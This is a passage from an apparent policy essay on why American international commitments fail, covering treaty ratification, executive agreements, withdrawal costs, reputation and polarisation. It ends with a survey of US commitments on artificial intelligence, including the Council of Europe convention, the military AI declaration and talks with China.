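George W. Bush won approval of the Moscow Treaty without major concessions, so by this reasoning Russia could infer less about American seriousness from it than from New START. The Iran nuclear deal had the opposite problem. It could not have won 67 votes, so Barack Obama's failure to submit it revealed little about his intentions.

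Martin tested her argument on American agreements from the 1980s and 1990s. She found little sign that presidents relied more on executive agreements when senators were less friendly, as they should have if they mainly used them to evade the Senate. Multilateral agreements, which she expected to be more valuable, were more likely to be treaties. Her evidence covers how presidents chose between treaties and executive agreements, and does not show that foreign governments believed the signal or that presidents kept the promises.

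Hathaway objects that Martin treated all executive agreements alike. A sole executive agreement clearly takes a president less political effort than a treaty, but an agreement that has to pass both houses may not. The objection is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from Martin's results about the choice between a treaty and an act of Congress.

A partner can learn only about the president who sends a signal, however convincing it is. Obama's efforts for New START could not show what a Republican successor would do. Senators' votes for a treaty provide some evidence of what the next president will do, since many of those senators will still be in office, but their support is separate from the current president's sincerity.

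The article *Why are some international agreements informal?* gives another reason for using treaties. By convention, a country that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it. Governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid such a visible pledge. A partner that accepts an informal agreement may therefore get one that is easier to conclude but less embarrassing to abandon.

### The case for a vote in both houses

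Hathaway disagreed with Martin about which form is more reliable. She argued that the United States should replace nearly all treaties with congressional-executive agreements, partly because they create stronger commitments. She meant only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the negotiated text. She did not think a statute authorising the president in advance to negotiate was an adequate substitute for a treaty.

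Part of her case is that when Congress approves an agreement by statute, it can make the necessary changes to American law at the same time. A treaty may need Congress to pass a separate law before American courts will enforce it, as the Supreme Court's *Medellín* decision had shown shortly before her article appeared.

She also argued that such agreements are harder to leave. A president can end the international obligation by notifying the partner, but only Congress can repeal a statute. If the statute requires American officials to do something whether or not the agreement is in force, they must continue after the president withdraws. Congress can also state in the statute when the president may withdraw, or forbid withdrawal until it passes another law.

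Hathaway thought that Congress probably could not reserve a say in withdrawal except by passing a new statute. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress control executive decisions without passing a law that the president could sign or veto. The 2023 NATO law requires either an act of Congress or a Senate vote before withdrawal. If Hathaway is right, the requirement of an act of Congress is legally sounder than the Senate vote.

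Her argument works best when Congress has written an independent duty into the law, which it often has not done. The statute approving the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, provided that its main trade provisions would lapse for any country that left the agreement. A president may also have enough power under other laws to undermine an agreement without leaving it. In March 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico although both houses had approved the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA. Within days he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules, but approval by Congress had given the agreement little protection.

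The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Hathaway quotes, saw some reason to require a large majority for international commitments, as the two-thirds rule does, because they can restrict later majorities. Hathaway replied that winning majorities in both houses might require as broad a consensus as winning two-thirds of the Senate. That depends partly on who controls Congress. A treaty almost always needs votes from both parties, but a party that controls both houses can approve an agreement with few votes from the other, unless opponents filibuster it in the Senate.

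Nyarko's results do not directly test Hathaway's claim, though they seem to contradict it. Congress votes on the finished text of very few congressional-executive agreements, so the others make up most of any large sample. Treaties could easily outlast the group as a whole even if the few agreements that Congress examined and approved lasted as long as treaties. Together, the two findings suggest that partners should distrust an agreement based only on an old statute, but they leave open whether an agreement recently approved by both houses is more reliable than a treaty.

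### What leaving a treaty costs

Other governments might punish a country for leaving one agreement by refusing to join it in others. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tested this with the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7 to 8 per cent fewer agreements with it. Countries outside the treaty do not change their behaviour.

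According to a conference version of the article, Schmidt recorded 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. In 572 cases, a country left while other members remained bound. He focused on the 222 cases in which the country was the first to leave, because one departure can encourage others.

For each departure, Schmidt counted how many treaties other countries joined each year that the departing country had already ratified. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members:

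(members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

This calculation removes changes that affect both groups, such as a general decline in treaty-making. In Schmidt's simplified example, members' average falls from 1.5 new ratifications to 0.5, while non-members' falls from 1 to 0.5. Members' average falls by 0.5 more than non-members', and he attributes that difference to the withdrawal.

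The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have developed alike without the withdrawals. Schmidt therefore matched each member with non-members that had a similar history of cooperation with the departing country, and similar trade, power and political systems. The two groups' ratifications had followed parallel paths before the withdrawals. He also repeated the analysis as if each withdrawal had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop before the real date. This makes it less likely that relations had already worsened for some other reason, though a hidden difference between the groups could still affect the result.

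In the seven years after a withdrawal, members' ratifications fell by an average of 7.9 per cent relative to those of non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. The average treaty in the data had about 25 members, which together would have been expected to make 368 such ratifications over seven years. A withdrawal reduced that total by 29, to 339, a loss of little more than one ratification per member.

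The loss of cooperation after a withdrawal is real but small for a government that badly wants to leave. It was larger after well-publicised withdrawals. Leaving economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, which Schmidt attributes to the direct harm these departures do to the remaining members. After withdrawals from human rights and environmental treaties, cooperation declined only on the same subject.

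Schmidt attributes the difference between members and non-members to the fact that members have lost a partner and often have to defend the treaty in public, so they take the withdrawal personally. Australia was not a participant in the Iran deal. When Trump left it, the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it.

Warning that a country will leave an agreement does not necessarily soften the other members' reaction. NATO governments knew in advance that France intended to leave the alliance's agreement on the status of foreign troops in 1966, but they were still angry and tried to punish France. A president who openly changes American policy after an election may therefore be acting honestly and still damage relations with the other members of an agreement.

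### Whose reputation suffers

Schmidt's result for non-members counts against the simplest theory of reputation, which holds that every government trusts a country less after it breaks a commitment. Withdrawals are public, so non-members could have drawn that lesson too. Researchers disagree about what foreign governments learn instead.

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a country has several reputations. Governments break agreements when the burden of complying outweighs what the agreement is worth to them, and that burden varies by subject. A breach should therefore reduce trust mainly in agreements exposed to the same kind of burden, and only if the country values them no more than the agreement it broke. Abandoning a minor environmental agreement would do little to reduce trust in a vital military alliance.

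By this reasoning, a government considering an arms agreement with the United States should give little weight to the American departures from the Paris Agreement or UNESCO, and more to those from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. Schmidt finds that some withdrawals affect other subjects, which suggests that foreign governments do not separate subjects this strictly. However, the lost ratifications could reflect anger or retaliation as much as lower trust.

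In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz studied three centuries of government borrowing and found that investors judged borrowers by the circumstances in which they paid or defaulted. A government that kept paying during a crisis gained more trust than one that paid in prosperous times. Investors became especially wary of governments that defaulted without the excuse of a crisis.

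Under five presidents, the United States spent decades destroying its chemical weapons, an expensive and technically difficult obligation. That persistence is better evidence of American reliability than Trump's decision to stay in the 1992 climate convention during his first term, when membership required little of him. But lessons from debt apply only partly to security agreements. Investors observe payments often and can charge a doubtful borrower more interest, while a partner in a security agreement may get only one serious test of whether it judged the other country correctly.

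Rachel Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, questioned whether reputation belongs to the country. Foreign governments may blame the leader who broke a promise and give the next one a fresh start. Or the damage may outlast the leader, and successors will bear much of it. Either way, the prospect of a bad national reputation may do little to restrain a president who will soon leave office.

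If foreign governments punish only the leader responsible, voters can restore cooperation by choosing someone else, and a leader who fears losing office has a reason to keep promises. This incentive is weak in the United States, where few voters choose a candidate based on foreign policy and a second-term president cannot run again. If foreign governments punish the country instead, the harm comes late. In Schmidt's data, members' cooperation was still below its earlier level ten years after a withdrawal, which is longer than an American president can now normally serve.

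Recent American cases fit both accounts. Other members readily accepted the United States back into the Paris Agreement under Joe Biden, which is consistent with their having blamed Trump personally. Iranian negotiators, however, asked Biden to guarantee the conduct of his successors, apparently because they blamed the way American commitments pass from one president to the next. Iran also had more to lose from another reversal, so the two reactions may reflect different risks as much as different beliefs about who was to blame.

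### Do democracies keep their commitments?

Elections might make a country either more or less reliable. A democratic leader who breaks a promise may lose support at home, and usually needs other politicians to agree to a major change of policy. But elections also replace the people who made the promise with people who opposed it.

The best large-sample evidence comes from military alliances, because a war forces each ally to act. Alan Sabrosky's 1980 study *Interstate Alliances* found that allies fought together in only 27 per cent of the wars that tested them. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared allies' conduct with what each treaty required. Some allies had promised only to stay neutral, or to help against a particular enemy. Measured against these specific terms, allies honoured their commitments about three-quarters of the time.

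*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that democracies were less likely than other countries to violate their alliances in wars between 1816 and 1944. It also found that governments were more likely to violate an alliance if their country's power or political institutions had changed since signing. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) found instead that democracies were less likely than other countries to join a war on an ally's side. It attributed this to shifting majorities that make it hard for a democracy to keep to one policy.

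The studies partly measure different things. A democracy that promises little and stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has kept its word by Leeds's test but failed to help its ally by the other study's. A partner can reduce that ambiguity by reading exactly what the democracy has promised. Leeds's test is more relevant to whether a government will carry out a written obligation, while the other result should worry an ally hoping for help beyond the text.

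Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) also examined leadership changes in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. When a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous one, non-democracies became more likely to break alliances, but democracies did not. This counts against the idea that elections generally make commitments worthless.

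However, the explanation for why democracies are reliable fits the United States poorly. Legislatures and courts can make democracies dependable because a leader needs their agreement to change course. American presidents face those obstacles when they join a treaty but can usually withdraw from one on their own. The political parties have also moved further apart since most of the agreements in these samples were made.

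### What averages can say about a rare security agreement

Only 9 of the 222 withdrawals in Schmidt's main sample were from security treaties, so his average mostly reflects economic and human rights treaties. He turned to the French case partly because there were so few security cases. His data also exclude agreements between two countries, such as New START, and political commitments, such as the Iran deal, and they end in 2010, before Trump's withdrawals.

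Blandford (2011) argues in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that breaking international law can lead other countries to identify the violator as a threat. Scholars usually define the reputational cost more narrowly, Blandford notes, as exclusion from future treaties. If that were the only cost, international law might seem powerless in matters of security, because exclusion would probably not deter a president who thought an arms agreement endangered the country from leaving it.

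Retaliation after a security agreement fails can be much more serious than a failure to ratify a treaty. Schmidt's measure would not have captured Iran's return to higher enrichment after the United States left the nuclear deal. The average effect on treaty-making can therefore be small even if the consequences in a particular case are very large.

Alliance studies come closer to the stakes of an arms agreement, but they have their own bias. They measure reliability mainly after a war has started, and an enemy is more likely to attack when it doubts that the allies will help. The most dependable alliances may prevent wars and so never be counted. The finding that governments kept their obligations about three-quarters of the time may therefore understate how reliable alliances are overall. Nor does it imply a 25 per cent chance that the United States would break a new arms agreement, which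 might go years without a crisis or might face a hostile president after the next election.

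## Institutional constraint, change of mind or bad faith

Averages over hundreds of treaties cannot explain why a particular American commitment failed, so individual cases are more useful. In each case, it matters whether the president tried to win approval, whether partners could foresee when he signed that the Senate would refuse, whether the United States kept to the terms without the Senate's approval, and whether the person who ended the commitment could have kept it.

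| Agreement and year signed or joined | Did the president try to win approval? | Could partners foresee a refusal? | Did the United States keep to the terms without Senate approval? | Could the person who ended it have kept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes. Carter submitted it within days, then asked for a delay | Only as a risk | It kept to the limits until November 1986 | Yes. Reagan chose to exceed them |
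| CTBT, 1996 | Yes, but late and with little organisation | Largely. Republicans controlled the Senate | Yes. No American nuclear explosion has come to light | Nobody has ended it |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1998 | No | Yes, from the 95–0 vote | No. Congress blocked the rules needed to carry it out | Hardly. Bush opposed it, but he also lacked the votes to ratify it |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No, though Congress reviewed it | Yes | Yes, until May 2018 | Yes. Trump chose to leave |
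| Paris Agreement, 2016 | No. Obama's negotiators designed it to avoid a vote | Yes | Partly. In 2025 it skipped the annual conference and a mandatory report | Yes. Trump chose to leave twice |
| New START, 2010 | Yes, at a high price | Only as a risk | The Senate approved it within nine months | It ran its full term. Trump declined to extend its limits informally |

Senate opposition helped prevent ratification of SALT II, the test ban treaty and Kyoto. It also led Obama to structure the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal so that neither needed a Senate vote. But the Senate did not end any of the six commitments. Presidents decided to stop observing SALT II, the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement when they could have continued. Institutional constraint therefore explains most of the failures to join, while change of mind explains the departures.

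None of the six is a clear case of bad faith. Clinton was open about his decision not to submit Kyoto, and Obama had good reason to expect a defeat when he did not seek a vote on the test ban. The talks with Iran in February 2026 gave partners more reason to suspect bad faith, because the United States attacked two days after a round of them, but the timing does not prove that the talks were never serious.

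### What other governments could have known

The two-thirds rule has been public since 1787, and a foreign ministry can count hostile senators before it makes concessions. A signature subject to ratification is a conditional promise, and a country does not break it when the condition fails. Other countries also sign treaties subject to ratification. China, like the United States, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it, although China's leaders do not face an independent legislature.

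Senators have often given partners specific warnings. The Byrd–Hagel resolution preceded Kyoto, and the Republican letter to Iran preceded the nuclear deal by four months. The New York Review of Books reports that Mitch McConnell, then the Republican majority leader, also sent an aide to tell foreign emissaries how his party planned to overturn any agreement reached in Paris. McConnell said publicly that Obama's commitments there would rest on "a house of cards".

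Some partners took account of this. At the Paris climate talks, other governments accepted a wording change so that Obama could join without Senate approval. Iran kept enough centrifuges to resume enrichment if the United States left the nuclear deal.

American restraint also reduced the harm when the Senate did not approve a treaty. The United States observed the limits in SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for years while both were unratified, and it has not resumed nuclear test explosions since the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration dismantled a missile submarine to stay within the SALT II limits, although it did not intend to ratify the treaty. A government that never meant its promises would have had little reason to do that. Presidents also had military reasons for restraint, but treaty partners still benefited from it.

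A legislature that is hard to persuade can even make a country more reliable once it has agreed. Rachel Myrick's *America Is Back—but for How Long?* (2021) cites Lisa Martin's finding that parliaments involved early in EU negotiations were better at carrying out the resulting rules, even if they had begun as sceptics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which successive presidents carried out after hard bargaining in the Senate, fits this pattern.

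### Choices the Constitution did not force

Institutional constraint explains the test ban treaty's defeat less well than the treaty's history might suggest, because more senators voted against it than for it. The Constitution required Clinton to get the Senate's consent, but the treaty would have failed even if a simple majority had been enough.

How to classify this vote depends on who counts as the government. If only the president does, any treaty the Senate defeats is one the government wanted but could not ratify. If the Senate counts too, the United States considered the treaty and decided against it. The first view is more useful for judging whether Clinton was sincere. The second is closer to what happened for a foreign partner, which makes its agreement with the whole country.

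Senators also choose when to insist on the treaty procedure. When Republicans demanded in 2022 that Joe Biden submit any renewed Iran deal as a treaty, the law professor David Koplow told Roll Call that the Republicans cared less about the separation of powers than about killing the deal. A 2020 essay by a former American diplomat for the Carnegie Endowment similarly accuses Republicans of opposing the disability rights convention to deny Obama a victory. The Senate rejected the convention in 2012, with nearly all Republicans voting against it, even though Bob Dole, a former Republican leader badly wounded in the Second World War, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. Opponents also objected that the convention threatened American sovereignty and home schooling, so partisanship may not be the whole explanation.

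Presidents also made choices. None has asked the Senate to vote on the test ban since 1999, and none submitted Kyoto, Paris or the Iran deal to it as a treaty. They had good reason to expect defeat in the last three cases. But a president who does not submit an agreement also avoids the long and expensive bargaining that Obama undertook for New START, and a partner country cannot be sure what such bargaining would have achieved.

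The departures from Paris and the Iran deal are the hardest to explain by institutional constraint, because no institution required Trump to leave. E-International Relations' *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief* argues that he thought both agreements deeply flawed and felt no obligation to honour anything he had not negotiated himself. It adds that he seemed loyal to his own deals. That claim is now doubtful, because in 2025 he imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite the trade agreement his first administration had negotiated with them.

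The Senate contributed to these exits indirectly, which gives the constraint reading some support. Obama used kinds of agreement that were easy to leave because he could not get 67 votes. But Trump also left the INF Treaty and gave notice that he would leave the 1992 climate convention, both of which the Senate had approved with support from both parties.

Congress could make it harder for presidents to withdraw from treaties but has mostly chosen not to. Melvyn Levitsky, a former American ambassador, told Roll Call that the law on withdrawal is "a gray area because the Congress wants to leave it a gray area". He thought members want to assert a right to be consulted but do not want to test it against a president. American officials who attribute a president's freedom to withdraw entirely to the Constitution therefore overlook years of inaction by Congress.

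Foreign governments also probably do not discount American signatures as fully as the constraint reading assumes. Bower, a political scientist, describes heavy international criticism after the 1999 vote, which many saw as another sign that the United States exempted itself from common rules. Some of that criticism was probably meant to press Washington to reconsider. But governments had made concessions in 1995 and 1996 in return for an American test ban, and they could not recover them by lowering their expectations afterwards.

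### Polarisation as a common cause

Many political scientists trace both the failures to join and the departures to the growing distance between the two American parties. Kenneth Schultz, who also worked on the theory of the ratification premium, set out this argument in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American research institute, he expected polarisation to do four kinds of damage:

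- Presidents find it harder to win support from both parties for risky undertakings such as treaties or military action.
- The parties disagree about why past policies failed, so the country learns less from them.
- Policy changes sharply when a new party takes office, which makes promises to allies and adversaries less believable.
- Foreign governments can interfere in American politics by exploiting its divisions.

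The difficulty of approving treaties is an institutional constraint, while sharp policy changes between presidents are changes of mind. If Schultz is right, a more divided country will have more of both. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* extends his argument to treaties already in force, predicting that the United States will find it harder to stay in them.

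Jeffrey Peake (2022), in *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, examined 1,000 treaties from 1949 to 2020 and 3,045 published executive agreements from George W. Bush's second term to Trump's first. According to a review of the book, Isidora Pop-Lazić's *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy* (2023), Peake counted the treaties that presidents sent to each Senate, estimated how long the Foreign Relations Committee typically took over them, and analysed which ones stalled. He treats party conflict as the most important domestic influence on a treaty's chances, and he found that treaties with many members were even less likely than others to win approval. He also found that presidents relied increasingly on their own authority to make executive agreements.

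Peake puts only part of the blame on presidents. In a 2015 paper on Bush and Obama, cited by Roll Call, he argued that they had broken a twentieth-century norm that most significant agreements should be treaties or have some direct input from Congress. But he noted that most treaties sent to the Senate had stalled without a vote, and asked whether a president should do nothing.

Party conflict may not explain the whole decline in treaties. *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* suggests that the number of treaties rises and falls with world events. The end of the Cold War created unusual opportunities for cooperation, and trade agreements multiplied in the 1990s, so some later decline was likely anyway. Peake's evidence on delays is less open to this objection because it concerns treaties that presidents had already submitted. The delays may understate the problem if presidents now submit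 only treaties they expect the Senate to approve.

In her 2025 book, *Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick examines whether polarisation weakens three advantages that researchers usually attribute to democracies: stable policy, credible signals to adversaries and reliability towards allies. All three depend on voters and other politicians being able to hold a leader to account. In an interview about the book, *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) explains that polarised voters care more about getting their preferred policy than about how the country enters or leaves agreements. Congress also becomes worse at checking the president, who can then make and break commitments alone. According to Foreign Affairs (2018), this check weakens whichever party controls Congress, because the president's own party defers to him and a hostile majority produces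 deadlock.

Myrick tested the argument about voters in a survey of 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Half were asked to imagine that Kamala Harris had won and half that Trump had. They then read how the new president responded to a crisis with an adversary. Respondents tended to approve of the response when the president belonged to their own party and to disapprove of the same response when the president did not. This gap was widest among strong partisans. The scenarios did not involve leaving a treaty, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a president who leaves one can expect most of his own voters to support him.

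In her case study of the Iran deal, Myrick reports that many White House officials at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement. The approaching 2016 presidential primary then gave Republicans in Congress a reason to oppose it, and the deal went ahead without their support. She wonders whether a less divided Congress might have supported a lasting version. Iran, which had its own limits, would also have had to accept it.

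Other researchers think these accounts exaggerate partisan division. The SSRC, an American research council, published an analysis of 678 prominent congressional votes on foreign policy between 1991 and 2014. At least 90 per cent of one party opposed at least 90 per cent of the other in only 4 per cent of cases. In 56 per cent, at least 90 per cent of each party voted the same way, or the measure passed without a recorded vote.

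These figures are a useful correction on foreign policy in general but are less informative about treaties. By the same measure, the 1999 vote on the test ban treaty was strongly polarised. The New START vote was not, yet that treaty came within a few votes of defeat. The figures also exclude treaties that never reach the floor.

Friedman (2024) argues that American ambitions have grown beyond what the two parties agreed on in the early Cold War, and that disputes over the newer goals do not show that either party has abandoned the older commitments. This argument fits the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, which Republicans opposed from the start, better than it fits the INF Treaty, a central Cold War agreement that the Senate overwhelmingly supported.

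Myrick herself notes that foreign policy divides American parties less than it divides those in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. Republicans and Democrats in Congress still often agree on sanctions, defence spending, technological competition with rivals and human rights abroad. Only some of these subjects require treaties, and none requires the United States to accept limits on its own weapons.

### How the division looks from abroad

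In April 2021 Biden told Congress that foreign leaders kept asking him how long America would be back. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister, had observed the 2020 election campaign and said many European leaders would no longer assume they could trust the United States, even on basic matters. Myrick reads such remarks as a response to the party divide as well as to Trump.

In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) tested this explanation in Britain in October 2018 by dividing about 2,000 adults into three groups. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed on policy, another that they increasingly disliked each other, and the third read nothing about either. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

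Reading about policy disagreement lowered ratings of future partnership by about 0.2 points and made people 7 percentage points more likely to doubt that the United States would be a reliable future partner. Reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect. Myrick concluded that people abroad worry more about policy changing with each president than about hostility among Americans.

She also concluded that polarisation damages trust in future agreements more than in existing ones, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. Reading about policy disagreement lowered confidence that the United States would defend Britain by 0.13 points, compared with 0.18 and 0.22 for the two statements about future partnership. With a margin of error of about 0.17 points either way, these estimates are too imprecise to show a difference. Myrick reports in *Featured Graduate Student Research* that a parallel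 experiment with 150 members of Parliament also found that thinking about American polarisation made opinions of the United States more negative. This matters because legislators have more influence over agreements than the general public.

A later experiment found much larger effects. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, surveyed 6,009 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States in August 2024. Respondents imagined an American government in 2028, and the researchers randomly varied its features. Each feature changed the share of respondents with a favourable view of that government:

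| Feature of the imagined government | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A highly polarised public, compared with one that is not | −17.6 |
| A very partisan president, compared with a moderate | −14.6 |
| Divided government, compared with unified | −8.7 |
| A Democratic majority in Congress, compared with a Republican one | +4.1 |

The president's party made little difference. The dysfunctional features also reduced confidence that the United States could deter attacks on its allies. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* suggests that concern about American reliability may persist after a change of party. But the survey described partisan presidents as holding "extreme" beliefs, and many people would dislike any government described that way. It also measured opinions of a hypothetical government, and few governments consult such opinions when deciding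 on treaties.

Interviews with specialists reflect governments' thinking more closely. For *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance* (2024), Michaela Dodge interviewed experts in allied countries, who expected American policy to become more unpredictable. They were concerned about the conduct of Obama and Biden as well as Trump. Dodge also notes that Congress delayed aid for Ukraine until April 2024 in a dispute over immigration, and that other allies took the delay as a sign of how Washington might treat them.

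Some allies have prepared for American unreliability. They have increased military spending, kept in contact with both American parties and moved much of the coordination of Ukraine aid to NATO. European governments have discussed alternatives to American nuclear protection, and polls in South Korea show high support for building nuclear weapons. Dodge acknowledges that the threat from Russia probably explains more of the spending than American politics does.

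Rival governments have cited American unreliability in arguments, as Russia did when it rejected Congress as an excuse for the US failure to ratify the test ban. There is less evidence that they act on it. Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, used events data to test whether rivals became more hostile after rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Neither this study nor a second one in the same article found robust evidence that polarisation emboldens American adversaries. Rivals could still demand more before signing an agreement, which the events data test would not detect.

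### Whether the motive matters to the partner

A partner might reasonably say that these distinctions are of no use to it. Iran lost the same oil sales and foreign investment whether Trump left the nuclear deal out of conviction, partisanship or dishonesty. On this view, a partner only needs to know how likely a commitment is to fail and how much it would lose if that happened.

This is right about the size of the loss, but the partner also has to decide how to protect itself, and that depends on the cause. If the obstacle is the approval procedure, the partner can ask the president to involve Congress before the text is final. Having senators at the talks is not enough, as Kyoto showed. Bargaining over their demands worked better for the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it weakened other members' inspection rights.

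Approval by Congress gives less protection against a later president who changes the policy, as the end of the INF Treaty showed. To guard against that, the partner needs to make leaving harder. The Paris Agreement's exit clause kept the first American absence short by delaying Trump's withdrawal until after the 2020 election. A partner can also deliver its benefits gradually, so that a president who leaves loses the rest. Myrick's survey suggests that the partner should not count on American voters to punish a president for leaving. Dodge recommends involving leaders of the other party from the start, since they may be in power when the policy next comes under pressure.

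Neither remedy works against bad faith. A government that intends to cheat can submit a treaty to the Senate, accept a long notice period and violate the terms in secret. The partner then has to verify compliance and make its own performance depend on what it finds. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach in the INF Treaty, which let each country's inspectors check that the other was destroying its missiles.

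A partner often cannot tell which motive it faces. Verification and reciprocity are useful whatever the motive, because they limit the partner's losses from continuing to comply after the other side has stopped. They do not recover what it has already lost, and retaliation can make matters worse. Iran's return to higher enrichment did not win back the sanctions relief.

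## American commitments on AI so far

The United States has not ratified any treaty on artificial intelligence. It has signed one, which is not yet in force, and made several political commitments, the latest to China. None of these limits how powerful an AI system an American company may build.

| Commitment | Legal form | Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Public | No American withdrawal announced |
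| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Public | Not in force, and apparently never sent to the Senate |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political commitment | A sentence in each government's account of the meeting | Neither government has publicly renounced it |
| AI dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | Political commitment | Separate American and Chinese statements | No published results |
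| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Apparently a political commitment | None published | Known from the Treasury secretary's remarks |

The United States has also joined broader statements of principle. In November 2023, it and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for cooperation on the risks of advanced AI but required nothing specific. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Trump administration declined to sign the final statement.

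### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law comes from the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union. The United States was one of 11 non-members that helped draft it over two years, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Earlier international texts on AI were mostly voluntary, but this one imposes legal obligations on states that ratify it, as GPPi, a Berlin research institute, points out.

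Members must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each member can either apply the convention's rules directly, as the European Union and Norway have chosen to do, or take other suitable measures, as Ukraine has chosen to do. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It would therefore do little to restrain the military uses of AI that American and Chinese leaders have discussed.

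The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. In October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed the American signature, with no ratification or renunciation. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, so American ratification alone would not bring it into force.

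No president is publicly known to have sent the convention to the Senate. Biden had four and a half months to do so before leaving office. Trump had not sent it by August 2026, according to the Foreign Relations Committee's list. Presidents customarily submit human rights agreements to the Senate as treaties. The United States joined an earlier Council of Europe convention, on cybercrime, with the Senate's approval in 2006.

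The Trump administration does not appear to have announced whether it will ratify the AI convention or renounce the US signature, but its general statements make ratification unlikely. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He was describing the limits of talks with China, but the objection would apply at least as strongly to a binding convention.

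The interim duty on signatories requires little, because the convention mainly requires governments to set up safeguards in their own countries, and merely failing to do so is unlikely to violate that duty.

### Military AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The State Department published a revised version that November, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. These governments pledge to review new weapons for compliance with international law, train the people who use AI systems, test those systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They also pledge that senior officials will oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

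The February 2023 draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. The United States had already adopted the rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Biden then obtained a similar statement from Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

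As of mid-2026, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It required no change in American policy, and it neither provided for inspections nor defined human control. A system that warns a president within minutes that an attack has begun, and recommends a response, could strongly influence the decision while formally leaving it to a human. But the statement did publicly commit China to a principle it had not accepted in the American declaration.

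### The executive order Trump revoked

Trump's reversal of Biden's domestic AI policy shows how quickly an American policy can end when it rests on a president's authority. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

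Revoking the order broke no international commitment, because the order was not a promise to other governments. The revocation was an openly announced change of policy after an election. But foreign officials who had taken the order as a sign of where American policy was heading had to revise their expectations. The government's AI Safety Institute, which had agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, continued under a new name, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

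Trump's own AI orders could end the same way. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order binds only the executive branch and cannot change how a statute defines AI. The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump that day is voluntary and contains no promise to other governments.

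Chinese commentators have tied American domestic rules to international talks. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote shortly before the September summit that the United States must first show that safety rules work on its own companies. This may be a bargaining position, since China has its own reasons to avoid outside limits. Even so, a voluntary accord is a weak answer for American negotiators to give.

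### The dialogue with China

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and compared how they view AI's risks and how they regulate it. The Chinese side also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, as Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports.

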